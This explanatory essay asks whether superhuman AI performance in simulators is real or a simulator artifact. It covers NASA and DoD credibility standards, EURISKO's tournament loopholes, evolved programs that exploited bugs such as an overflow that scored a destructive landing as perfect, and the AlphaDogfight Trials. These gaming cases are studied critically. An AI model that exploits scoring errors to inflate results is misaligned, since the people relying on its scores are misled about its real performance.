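# Judging whether superhuman performance in a simulator is real or a simulator artifact

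## What makes a simulator's result credible

Developers often train and test AI systems in simulators because practice in the real system would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A simulator is a program, rule set or staged environment that stands in for a real system and responds to an agent's actions. Examples include flight simulators, computer war games and mock office networks that engineers set up for AI agents to try to break into.

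Sometimes a system trained like this beats the best human experts inside the simulator with a strategy that no expert uses. We can't tell from the score alone why the strategy works. The experts may have overlooked something about the task for decades, or the whole strategy may depend on a mistake in the simulator, such as a missile that never runs out of fuel.

Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number its designers chose to represent success. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on observations, usually in the form of a trained neural network. During training in a simulator, the algorithm learns only from the simulator's responses. A fidelity gap is any difference between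 those responses and the real system's. Every simulator has such gaps, because a model that copied every detail would be impractical to build and hard to use, and most of them do no harm. A result is a simulator artifact if closing a fidelity gap would make the performance disappear.

### What "superhuman" can mean

The word covers three separate claims. Below, S and R are the average scores in the simulator and the real system, π is the policy, and h is the best humans.

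- The policy wins under the simulator's rules: S(π) > S(h).
- The skill transfers, meaning that the policy keeps its performance in the real system: R(π) is close to S(π).
- The policy would beat humans in the real task: R(π) > R(h).

How well a policy transfers to the real system is a separate question from whether it beats humans there. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the policy scores 90 in the simulator and experts score 70. If the policy drops to 75 in the real system while the experts stay at 70, transfer is mediocre but the policy still beats them. If the policy instead scores 88 in the real system and the experts score 92, because the simulator had deprived them of cues they rely on (the feel of an aircraft, for example), transfer is excellent but the claim to beat humans is false. A claim about the real task therefore requires measuring humans on that task, not just in the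 simulator.

For a few tasks, the rules the simulator implements are the whole task. A program that implements the rules of Go has no significant fidelity gap, so unfamiliar moves that win in the program are also good moves in the real game.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction between two ways reinforcement learning researchers use simulators. Solving a simulator means finding the best policy for that simulator. The makers of AlphaGo did this for Go, and an engineer might do it with a model of an unbuilt wastewater plant. Using a simulator as a proxy means studying how an algorithm would learn after deployment, in a single world that the experimenter doesn't control and where bad actions have harmful consequences.

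Vandergrift and colleagues define a simulator as software that records what happens without any physical consequences. An experimenter can therefore do things that no real deployment allows, such as running many copies at once, returning the agent to any chosen state, or trying the same action from the same state several times to see the range of outcomes. These options affect the results considerably. When the researchers cut an algorithm called PQN from 128 parallel copies of a small arcade game to one, it learned much more slowly. On a toy problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, they let another algorithm restart from random states for the first 2 million steps. It learned a better policy than the same algorithm without those restarts, and it kept the advantage after the restarts stopped.

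The scoring also differs. Someone solving a simulator can keep the best policy found during training and discard the rest. Someone who cares about learning in deployment has to count the reward earned along the way, including any lost to failed experiments. One learning curve in the paper climbs and then decays, and whether that counts as success depends on which of these goals the reader has. Published work often leaves the goal unclear. The paper's example is Dreamer, a system that reached the state of the art in Minecraft. Its developers suggested that the ability could help robots learn in the real world, but they trained it on 64 copies of the game.

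Sim-to-real means training a policy in a detailed simulator and then installing it in the real machine. Vandergrift and colleagues expressly leave it out of their argument, though they note that solving a simulator is one of its steps. A solved simulator supports the claim that the policy wins under the simulator's rules, but it doesn't establish whether the policy will transfer to the real machine or how it would compare with humans at the real task.

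### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers who design spacecraft and weapons had to judge whether simulation results were credible before AI researchers did, and they have a fairly settled vocabulary for it. NASA's handbook on applying its simulation standard (NASA, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays will deliver. Parts of the station cast shadows on the arrays, so the program has to work out where the shadows fall. It simplifies this calculation by using a coarse geometry of the station and making little allowance for the width of the Sun's disc or for light bouncing off nearby hardware.

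Verification checks that a simulator was built as specified and computes correctly. For example, testing whether the code produces the shadow that its own coarse geometry implies doesn't require a real space station. Part of the work is ordinary software testing, and part is looking for numerical error, for instance by shrinking the time step until the result stops changing. NASA cautions that a result that has stopped changing may still fail the accuracy requirements.

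Validation is checking that the simulator's responses match the real system closely enough for a stated purpose. It requires a referent, the real-world data or system used for comparison. For the arrays, analysts compared the predictions with video stills from orbit and telemetry of the actual current, and found good agreement. NASA gives the program the highest mark for validation, saying the comparison covered the whole range of operation. That seems generous judging only by the handbook's plot, which shows two arrays over about an hour.

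Comparing a simulator with its referent under one set of conditions validates it only for those conditions. The domain of validation is the region that encloses all the conditions under which the two agreed, and it is probably the most useful idea in this literature for judging an AI result. That agreement is evidence that the simulator behaves like the world inside the region, but the simulator will usually produce numbers outside it too, where that evidence doesn't apply.

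Accreditation is a responsible body's decision that a simulator may be used for one stated purpose. A US Department of Defense instruction defines it as certification that a model or simulation "is acceptable for use for a specific purpose" (DoD, 2024). For example, someone with authority over the station's power budget might accredit the shadow program for planning that budget.

The decision to approve a program is tied to a purpose because a simulator can only be judged valid for a particular use. Suppose another team wants to use the program to estimate how much reflected light heats a panel. The code and its record against telemetry are unchanged, but the program almost leaves out reflected light, and the new estimate depends on it. NASA has a similar example from aerodynamics. Treating air as a perfect gas works for many flows below the speed of sound and somewhat above it, but the same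 model may mislead in the heat of entry into a planet's atmosphere, where real gases depart from that assumption. DoD therefore wants a statement of intended use that gives the class of problem, how users will run the simulation, and the kind of output they will take from it.

NASA's handbook describes much the same approach in different terms. Developers record a simulator's permissible uses when they finish testing it. When a later user proposes a specific use, someone checks it against that record. If the proposed use goes beyond what the simulator can support, the handbook allows either narrowing it or proceeding "at risk".

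### NASA's levels of evidence

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) is the more detailed of the two public schemes that matter here. NASA began developing it in response to a 2004 report on the lessons of the space shuttle Columbia accident. The standard applies to every kind of simulation. It is required for a project only when a directive invokes it, but NASA strongly recommends it wherever a simulation informs a critical decision.

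The standard assesses credibility in two parts. The capability assessment covers the simulator as its developers release it and has five factors, while the results assessment covers a particular user's results and has six. Each factor receives a level from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4.

| Assessment | Factor | What assessors ask | Evidence for level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | Where did the data behind the simulator come from? | All data traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
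| Capability | Verification | Does the simulator match its specification? | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors within requirements |
| Capability | Validation | Do outputs match the referent, and how close is the referent to reality? | All outputs match the real system in its real environment, over its full range |
| Capability | Development technical review | Who reviewed the work, and how independent were they? | Favorable independent review in which reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
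| Capability | Development process and product management | How well did the developers control their work? | Controlled processes, with measurements that drive improvement |
| Results | Use assessment | Does the proposed use fit the permissible uses? | Use inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Results | Input pedigree | Where did the data for this run come from? | All inputs traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
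| Results | Uncertainty characterization | How uncertain is the result, and why? | Statistical analysis of every output, covering all known sources of uncertainty |
| Results | Results robustness | How much does the result move when parameters move? | Measured sensitivities for most parameters and many combinations |
| Results | Use and analysis technical review | Who reviewed the analysis, and how independent were they? | Favorable independent review in which reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
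| Results | Use process and product management | How well did the users control their work? | Controlled processes, with measurements that drive improvement |

Level 1 of the validation ladder requires only a clear statement of the problem and a model design that addresses it. Level 2 requires at least some of the important outputs to agree with measurements from a representative system. Level 3 requires all the important outputs to agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, with test points across a significant part of the operating range. Level 4 requires every output to agree with measurements from the real system in its actual operating environment, across the full operating range. Levels 2 to 4 also allow comparison with a more faithful simulation, if that simulation has itself reached the same level.

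There is no partial credit, and NASA advises against combining the factors into one score because they are largely independent. For example, thoroughly tested code can't make up for a referent that doesn't resemble the real system.

In the use assessment, the upper levels go to uses that closely resemble earlier ones, because a record of past success is part of the evidence. A use that departs substantially from all earlier ones gets level 1 at most. If an AI's unfamiliar strategy takes the simulator into situations that earlier users never visited, it arguably belongs near the bottom on this factor, however good the simulator is. The low level would reflect the lack of similar past uses and wouldn't be evidence against the strategy.

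NASA-STD-7009B does not set a pass mark. It "levies no requirements" about which levels to reach; someone only has to determine and report them. Each project sets its own thresholds, considering how much harm a wrong decision could do, and reports any shortfall. A simulator with level 1 for validation can therefore comply, so a reader told that a simulation "follows the NASA standard" still needs the eleven levels to judge its credibility.

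The rule on warnings requires users to stay within the permissible uses and the domains of verification and validation, or else to put a warning on both the simulator and the results. The warning must state which kind of limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this probably affected the results. A report to decision makers must carry similar warnings about broken assumptions, unmet acceptance criteria and known defects, each with at least a qualitative estimate of its effect. It must also give the uncertainty or state clearly that no estimate exists.

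The warning this rule requires would alert a reader to a gap that the levels can miss. Level 3 of the use assessment requires only that a use fall within the domain of verification, where the program is known to compute correctly. A result could therefore score three out of four on that factor even if it came from a region where nobody has ever compared the simulator with reality.

NASA's handbook, approved in February 2026, advises teams to set the criteria for a good match before they start validating. Otherwise the incoming data and a shortage of money for more tests can influence what people call acceptable. The handbook also has new guidance for simulators built from data by machine learning. Such a simulator can fit its validation data too closely and do badly everywhere else, so the team should tune it on one part of the data and hold back the rest for the check. If a simulator predicts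 something beyond the existing data and later operation confirms the prediction, its maintainers may extend the domain of validation to include the new conditions. A successful trial of a surprising AI strategy in the real system would therefore count as evidence about the simulator as well as the policy.

### The Defense Department's rules for test simulations

The Pentagon can't stage every test it needs to judge whether weapons work. An enemy missile may be unavailable, or a battle may be too big or dangerous to rehearse. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102, in force since December 9, 2024) governs simulations whose results replace live test data.

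A military service's operational test agency accredits simulators for operational tests, which examine whether a system is effective and suitable for its mission. The live-fire test organization accredits them for live-fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality. The manager who develops and maintains the simulator is also responsible for verifying and validating it, so the people who produce the evidence for accreditation don't judge it.

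The accreditation plan comes first and sets the acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty in the results the testers will tolerate for the intended use. These criteria then shape the plan for collecting live data. The simulator predicts the outcome of a live test, the testers run the test, and the developers use the discrepancy to refine the simulator before the next prediction. Data used to correct the simulator can't also show that it is credible, so DoD forbids validating a simulation with data that helped to create, fit or train it.

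Under Pentagon rules, a simulation can be accredited only after its verification and validation are complete for the intended evaluation, "in the intended domain or region of the operational envelope". The envelope is the range of conditions in which the weapon is supposed to function. For programs that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees, accreditation must also come before the "runs for record", whose results go into the official evaluation, unless the Director approves a waiver. The Pentagon is stricter here than NASA, which lets a project use a simulator outside its domain as long as the results carry a warning.

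Live data never cover everything, however, and the manual has rules for the remainder:

- Planners should collect live data so as to keep extrapolation to a minimum.
- Where no live data exist, analysts must discuss the simulation's results in the light of its limitations, and the lack of data may rule out accreditation for that region altogether.
- Teams short of data may break a model into parts and validate each part along with the connections between them, some of it in the laboratory.
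- Physical law or other well-established knowledge can sometimes carry a result from a tested region into an untested one, provided that the analysts understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

Allowing extrapolation from physical laws seems right, because extending a well-understood equation is better justified than hoping that a curve continues. But it requires knowing which parts of a simulator rest on such laws and which rest on guesses, and a large simulation contains both.

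The manual also distinguishes statistical from systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects, and more samples reduce it. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown but constant error in the measurement or simulation, and its size doesn't depend on the number of samples. The distinction matters for AI results because after a policy has won a million simulated fights, almost no statistical uncertainty remains about its score in the simulator, but any error in how the simulator models missiles would still affect every fight.

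### A user that searches for the highest score

All of this was written mostly on the assumption that the user is an engineer who picks a scenario, runs it and accepts the result. The engineer may be careless or hopeful, but isn't searching the program for errors that produce a favorable number.

Both agencies consider surprises. NASA recommends training staff to recognize unrealistic results and to send feedback on any that "defy explanation". In the handbook, NASA tells validators to include unintended and unexpected inputs, and it mentions that assessors need to address how using AI to generate a simulator's inputs affects credibility. But NASA's detailed advice on AI concerns models that learn from data to predict a real system, such as whether the training data are representative and whether the network is the right size. There, NASA says little about agents that act inside the simulator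 and get a reward for the outcome.

Engineers in the solar array example might let a reinforcement learning agent choose the panel angles, with the predicted current as its reward. The program was validated on telemetry from angles the station really used, and nothing in the reward keeps the agent near them. If the coarse geometry omits a strut, the program may compute full sunlight at an odd angle where the real panel would be in shade. An engineer planning next week's power budget would probably never try that angle, but training pushes the agent toward it because the reward there is highest. The program could deserve its top validation mark for the engineer's purpose, and that mark would still be almost no evidence that the agent's plan would work on the real station.

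The same problem affects how testers choose their samples. DoD recommends experimental designs that spread test points across the whole space of conditions, which is a sensible way to estimate a simulator's overall accuracy. But if the simulator is badly wrong in one percent of that space, a modest set of test points could easily miss the bad region, and ordinary users would seldom encounter it. A policy that benefits from the error may spend nearly all its time there.

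Even the warning that NASA requires for results outside the domain of validation is harder to apply when a policy chooses the actions. An engineer who sets up a scenario knows the inputs and can check them against that domain before running it. A policy may start well inside the domain and, a few hundred actions later, steer into situations outside it. Unless someone logs those situations and compares them with the conditions that validators tested, nobody will know that the warning is needed, and the results will go out without it.

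## How search finds a simulator's errors: EURISKO and evolved programs

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a war game tournament using a fleet he had designed with the help of his program EURISKO. Experienced players had jeered at the fleet. The simulator here was a printed rulebook, so we can often identify the rule that each trick relied on.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports about 50 choices per ship with roughly ten values each, which gives something like 10^50 possible ship designs. The battles left little room for tactics, so the fleet designs mostly decided them. The game's designers had modeled it with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints, and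 concluded that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most entrants brought something close to that.

EURISKO worked with concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) and could modify both. Lenat added 146 concepts to describe the game and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed general rules to explain the difference, checked them against earlier battles, and used the surviving rules to guide the next alterations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

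The alterations were random at first, but the results soon favored more ships, smaller ships and more armor. Lenat's final fleet had 96 ships, including 75 of one slow, heavily armored type that fought mainly with small missile weapons. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post that reprints the fleet list, explains that these 75 ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build under the rules.

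In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of Lenat's in the first exchange and lost 5. After four exchanges the enemy had one ship left and Lenat had 46. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a players' forum, Pete attributes this to Lanchester's law, an old military formula. It states that if every ship can fire at any enemy, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to the quality of each ship. Lenat's figures for the first exchange fit this. Each of the enemy's large ships sank three-quarters of a ship on average and each of Lenat's small ones sank about a twentieth, so a large ship was roughly 14 times as deadly. With 20 ships against 96, the enemy needed each ship to be 23 times as deadly to break even.

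EURISKO found one of its stranger designs by accident. In a simulated battle, the last survivor of an otherwise bad fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. EURISKO added a rule to include such a ship, then searched for another ship that could destroy one. In the final, Lenat faced another heavily armored fleet. He told his opponent that if he started losing, he would leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs, and restart the battle, as many times as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

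Lenat described other tricks in the same paper and in a companion, *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983).

| Design or tactic | How the rules made it work | What the organizers changed |
|---|---|---|
| An unhittable ship holds the line while the others undergo repairs | Ships could repair themselves during a battle | Banned repairs |
| Warships serve as fuel tenders and trade places with damaged ships | Tenders waited behind the lines but could swap in at once | Made the swap slower |
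| Fighters carry themselves to the battle, then drop the extra equipment | A fighter with just enough equipment needed no carrier | Made the design illegal |
| Ships that need 99 crew carry 101 | A hit cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, in this case 100 | Lenat mentions no change |
| Ships use fuel tanks that they can jettison | Dropping the tanks made a ship faster, though it might strand the ship afterwards | Banned the tanks for 1983 |

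The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, as Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO could not have found its first fleet that quickly, but many of its general heuristics still applied, such as choosing nearly extreme values. The new fleet was fast and had no armor, almost the opposite of the old one, and it also won. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. For example, damaged ships now sank themselves so they wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat said the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

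### How much of the win was EURISKO's

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for winning and the program 40. He went through its output every morning, deleted the rules he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He maintained that EURISKO had produced all the innovative designs and that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

Others doubt that the program deserves even 40 percent of the credit. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks the figure is probably too high because Lenat was promoting his software. Another suspects that much of the advantage came from automating the dice and bookkeeping, which let Lenat try far more battles than anyone playing by hand. The post itself suggests that anyone who simulates enough battles may be able to exploit the game, with or without EURISKO. In Pete's thread, one player infers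 that the detachable fuel tanks were Lenat's own idea.

Lenat's paper reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, which seems to me a better reason for doubt than any of these.

If another entrant arrived at the same approach, human players were capable of finding it. Hobby Pages also reports that 1981 had three such tournaments and no national playoff, and that conventional fleets won the other two.

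Some of the details are also hard to confirm. None of the crew figures in the published 1981 list is 101 (the main type of ship has 131), so the crew trick may belong to another design. Hobby Pages could not find the 1982 fleet list, and a player in Pete's thread says the published rules had no provision for ships that sink themselves. A referee may have allowed it at the tournament, but the story rests mainly on Lenat's word. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding the code in a public archive in 2023, and another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. Someone could therefore test how good its fleets get without Lenat's morning edits, which may give better evidence of how much the program contributed.

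### Whether the strategies were real

EURISKO's performance was real for the purpose of winning the tournament. The rulebook defined the actual task, much as the rules of Go do, and fleets that won in Lenat's program also beat human opponents at the table.

The wins provide almost no evidence about naval war. Lenat called the discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and thought few of them would apply to real naval design. A player in Pete's thread points out that the game gives every ship unlimited missiles, and the 1981 fleet relied on missiles. Nobody had compared the rules with real battles, so they could reach level 1 at most on NASA's validation ladder. Superior numbers may well beat superior ships in some real wars, but showing that would require other evidence.

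Lenat thought EURISKO benefited from its lack of common sense. The other designers applied rules that hold in real life, so they built the reasonable fleets that the game's creators expected. Their knowledge of real life hurt them in the tournament, though it could have helped them in an actual war.

### Bugs that evolved programs exploited

The tournament tricks needed no programming error, because the rules permitted most of them. In its chip design work, however, EURISKO introduced an error by removing a check on the edges of a grid, so that a cell at the right edge had a cell at the left edge as its neighbor. This produced a remarkably small memory circuit that would work as drawn only on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist. Lenat found the bug when he looked into why the circuit was so small. Verification would have caught it with a single test at the edge of the grid.

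In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate designs with random changes, score them, and breed from the best. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from submissions to an open call and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows that such exploits happen in many kinds of simulator but not how often they happen.

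In one case, an algorithm evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft with a cable. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft. Some evolved programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed, meaning that it exceeded the largest value the computer could store and wrapped around. The simulator then recorded a force of zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. Verification should have caught this error if it included testing the force calculation with extremely large inputs. Validation against records of ordinary landings would probably have missed it, because forces in ordinary landings are far smaller and nobody would deliberately subject an aircraft to such a large one.

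Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures exploited a numerical error. The simulator advanced time in small steps and treated motion as constant within each step, a good approximation for ordinary swimming. When a creature twitched small body parts very fast, the errors accumulated and gave it extra energy, so it moved through the water at impossible speeds. Shortening the time step, a standard verification test, would have exposed the error only in the twitching creatures, because normal swimmers would pass. Validation is harder for imaginary animals, but checking that energy is conserved could have worked instead.

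Neither kind of check would have helped with another of Sims's experiments, which scored creatures on their speed over the ground. Some creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and got a brief burst of speed by falling over instead of walking. The physics was right, since a real tower of that shape would fall the same way. The problem was the score, which didn't measure what Sims wanted, so this isn't a simulator artifact. Sims dealt with it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

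### Why the best score tends to have a favorable error

A policy's simulated score can be split into its real score and an error:

S(π) = R(π) + E(π)

The error E is whatever the fidelity gaps add to or subtract from a policy's score. Even if E averages zero over all policies, its average for the winner is above zero, because a policy is more likely to win when the error raises its score.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 policies, and each policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error. The real scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the simulated scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6 in the simulator. Real score and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts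 for half of the winner's simulated score, and its expected real score is about 2.3. The policy with the best real score would have reached about 3.2, but the developer can't identify it from the simulated scores.

More generally, the real share of the winner's lead in this model is

Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(E))

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, about 94 percent of the lead is real. A good simulator therefore still gives useful rankings, although the top score is somewhat inflated.

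Rerunning the winner in the same simulator doesn't remove the inflation, because E is a systematic error. The winner would score about 2.3 on average in a second simulator whose errors were unrelated to the first's. Two simulators that share code or assumptions could easily share the error.

With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the winner's expected score rises to about 6.9 in the simulator and 3.4 in reality. The artifact grows in absolute terms, but the real score also improves, so testing more policies is still worthwhile under these assumptions.

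That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one policy in 200 also triggers a bug worth 10 extra points. A batch of 1,000 will contain about five of these, and one of them will almost certainly win. The developer is then effectively choosing the best of five policies instead of 1,000, so the winner's expected real score falls from 2.3 to about 0.8. If the errors follow a power law with no upper limit, testing more candidates eventually pushes the winner's expected real score back toward zero, the average for all policies, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional skill.

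Training can also find exploits that are too rare to turn up in a random sample of policies. If only one policy in a billion exploits a bug, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. But a training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes and builds on those that raise the score. If twitching a little faster gives a creature a little more free energy, the algorithm can keep increasing the speed until it reaches the full exploit. EURISKO needed only some 10,000 battles to find its fleet among an astronomical number of designs. An overflow that raises the score only above some threshold gives the algorithm fewer small improvements to build on, but the algorithm needs to trigger it only once before it starts copying the policy that did so.

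Real performance usually has a ceiling. An aircraft can turn only so tightly, and a policy that already turns at that limit can't raise its real score by turning tighter. If the simulator contains an exploitable error, further training may raise the simulated score mostly through that error. The error's share of the score can therefore grow late in training, when the score begins to look superhuman.

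### How much a small error can matter

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores. The scores are discounted returns, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The lemma measures the simulator's error at each step by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any event at the next step. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if their possible outcomes don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, then for every policy

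|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

where V is the expected return. For ε = 0.01, the right side is 99 out of a possible 100.

The number is so large because each error affects everything that follows it. At worst, a wrong step replaces a future worth 100 with one worth 0, so a one percent error in the probabilities loses at most 1 point per step in expectation. With discounting, the steps add up to the equivalent of 100, which makes 100 points. That total is multiplied by 0.99 because an error affects only later rewards.

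A gap of 99 can't occur under these conditions, because the calculation keeps counting new disasters after a policy has already lost everything. Counting only the first divergence between simulator and reality gives a tighter limit of about 50, which a simple example reaches. In the simulator, a machine earns 1 point per step forever. The real machine has a one percent chance of breaking down at each step and earns nothing once it breaks. The simulator is off by at most one percent at each step, but the return is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality.

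The lemma's condition has to hold in every state, but developers often measure a simulator's average error on recorded behavior. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. The lemma can use an average error instead of the worst case, but only if the average is taken over the states that the policy itself visits.

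For example, suppose a simulator is completely wrong in one region and perfect everywhere else, and ordinary behavior is in that region on one step in 1,000. The average error for ordinary behavior is 0.001, and the lemma limits the gap to 9.9 points. If a trained policy is in the region on 90 percent of its steps, its average error is 0.9 and the formula gives a limit of 8,910 points. Since no gap can exceed 100 points, the lemma provides no assurance for the trained policy, even though the simulator and its accuracy on the recorded data are the same in both cases.

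The bound can also be far too pessimistic, partly because it counts errors that don't affect the reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly, but every policy whose task doesn't involve the television still gets exactly the right score. Total variation also ignores how close a wrong answer is. If a simulator always puts an aircraft one millimeter from its true position, the simulated and true positions never coincide, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. For this reason, Dann and colleagues often prefer measures that account for physical distance.

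Many real controllers also recover from small disturbances, while the general bound allows for a single error that ruins everything after it. If a policy recovers so well that its expected future return never differs by more than 10 points between any two states, the same one percent error can change its return by at most 9.9 points, a tenth of what the general bound allows.

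## Simulated dogfights and the flights that followed

Close-range air combat allows little recovery of that kind, because a pilot who loses the first exchange of gunfire may not get a second. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, mostly by flying straight at him and shooting before the two aircraft passed. American pilots are not allowed to practice that attack, and they disagreed about whether the agent had found a good tactic or a weakness in the simulator. Unlike the fleets in Lenat's war game, air combat agents could be tested in the real world, and by the end of 2022 AI agents were flying a real F-16.

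### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020. The trials prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program to put AI pilots into real aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organized the contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams took part, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin.

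APL built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls and the air around it. Each agent adjusted the stick, rudder and throttle of a simulated F-16 up to 50 times per simulated second, so it had to fly the aircraft itself rather than choose from a list of ready-made maneuvers.

APL trained its own best agent by self-play, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the software stored a copy as a future opponent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed combined self-play with 30 other opponents, including scripted pilots and imitations of rival teams' agents. An engineer at Heron Systems, the eventual winner, said its agent had at least 12 years of experience from 4 billion simulations.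 That works out to about a tenth of a second per simulation, so the 4 billion were probably individual decisions rather than whole fights.

Heron won the final against Lockheed 16–4. Its agent then faced a National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Neither side began any of the five fights with an advantage. Heron's agent turned toward Banger, kept its nose on him as they closed, and swerved away at the last moment. Banger lost all five fights. He survived the early passes only in the fifth, by maneuvering sharply out of the plane of the fight.

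The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding. It had 213 kills and 16 losses against other AI agents. In The War Zone, a Navy fighter pilot counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent against Banger and none by Banger.

Five fights are a small sample, and all five were against one man in a virtual reality headset. A policy with a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in 20. But Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course, often with head-on and side shots. Luck is unlikely to explain two sweeps by agents from different teams, so the claim that AI beat the experts under the simulator's rules is fairly secure.

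### What a head-on pass was worth

Pope and colleagues give the rules for damage. The gun was an invisible cone pointing out of the aircraft's nose, 2 degrees across, that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet. An opponent inside the cone lost health at a rate that depended on the distance r in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − r) / 2,500

The damage rate rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, and there was no damage closer than 500 feet. Both aircraft started with a health of 1.0, and an aircraft lost when its health reached 0 or its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

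An agent only had to point its nose at its opponent, with no trigger to pull and no shell travel time to account for. The cone was also generous at long range. It was about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet, roughly three times the wingspan of an F-16, and narrowed to about 17 feet at the near end.

The simulator also gave the agent the opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rate of rotation and remaining health without sensor noise, so the agent could aim precisely. A real aircraft has to estimate most of this from radar, cameras or the pilot's eyes, and it has no instrument that measures the opponent's remaining health.

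Suppose two aircraft fly at each other and the attacker holds its nose on the target all the way from 3,000 feet to 500. The damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5 per second. If the aircraft close at v feet per second, the pass lasts 2,500/v seconds, which gives

damage = 0.5 × 2,500/v = 1,250/v

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, or about 445 knots for each aircraft, the pass takes 1.7 seconds and does 0.83 damage, so the target survives with little health left. At 1,000 feet per second, the formula gives 1.25 damage, more than the target's entire health, and the target would be destroyed by the time the range fell to about 760 feet. A single pass with perfect aim is enough to win at any closing speed up to 1,250 feet per second.

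Fighter pilots normally try to work their way behind an opponent, which can take several turns. Under these rules, an attacker 2,000 feet behind the target would do 0.4 damage per second and need 2.5 seconds of steady aim to destroy it. A head-on pass could do similar damage at the start of the fight, before either side had gained a better position.

APL's standard reward favored the same behavior. It depended on the area under the curve of the opponent's damage over time, so early damage counted for more than late damage. An agent lost nothing for damage to itself unless the damage was fatal. But Lockheed wrote its own rewards, and Heron may have too.

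This explanation of the tactic is an inference from the published rules. Pope and colleagues give the damage formula but don't calculate the value of a head-on pass, and their paper covers Lockheed's agent, not Heron's. However, their account of the final fits the explanation well.

In a head-on pass both aircraft can shoot, so the advantage goes to whichever aims better or keeps attacking longer. Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Heron's continued. In a full pass, 23 percent of the damage occurs between 800 and 500 feet. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an agent that attacked for the full pass would do 1.0 damage and take 0.77 from one that broke off at 800 feet. It would win with a little health left, which is how Pope and colleagues report that most fights in the final ended.

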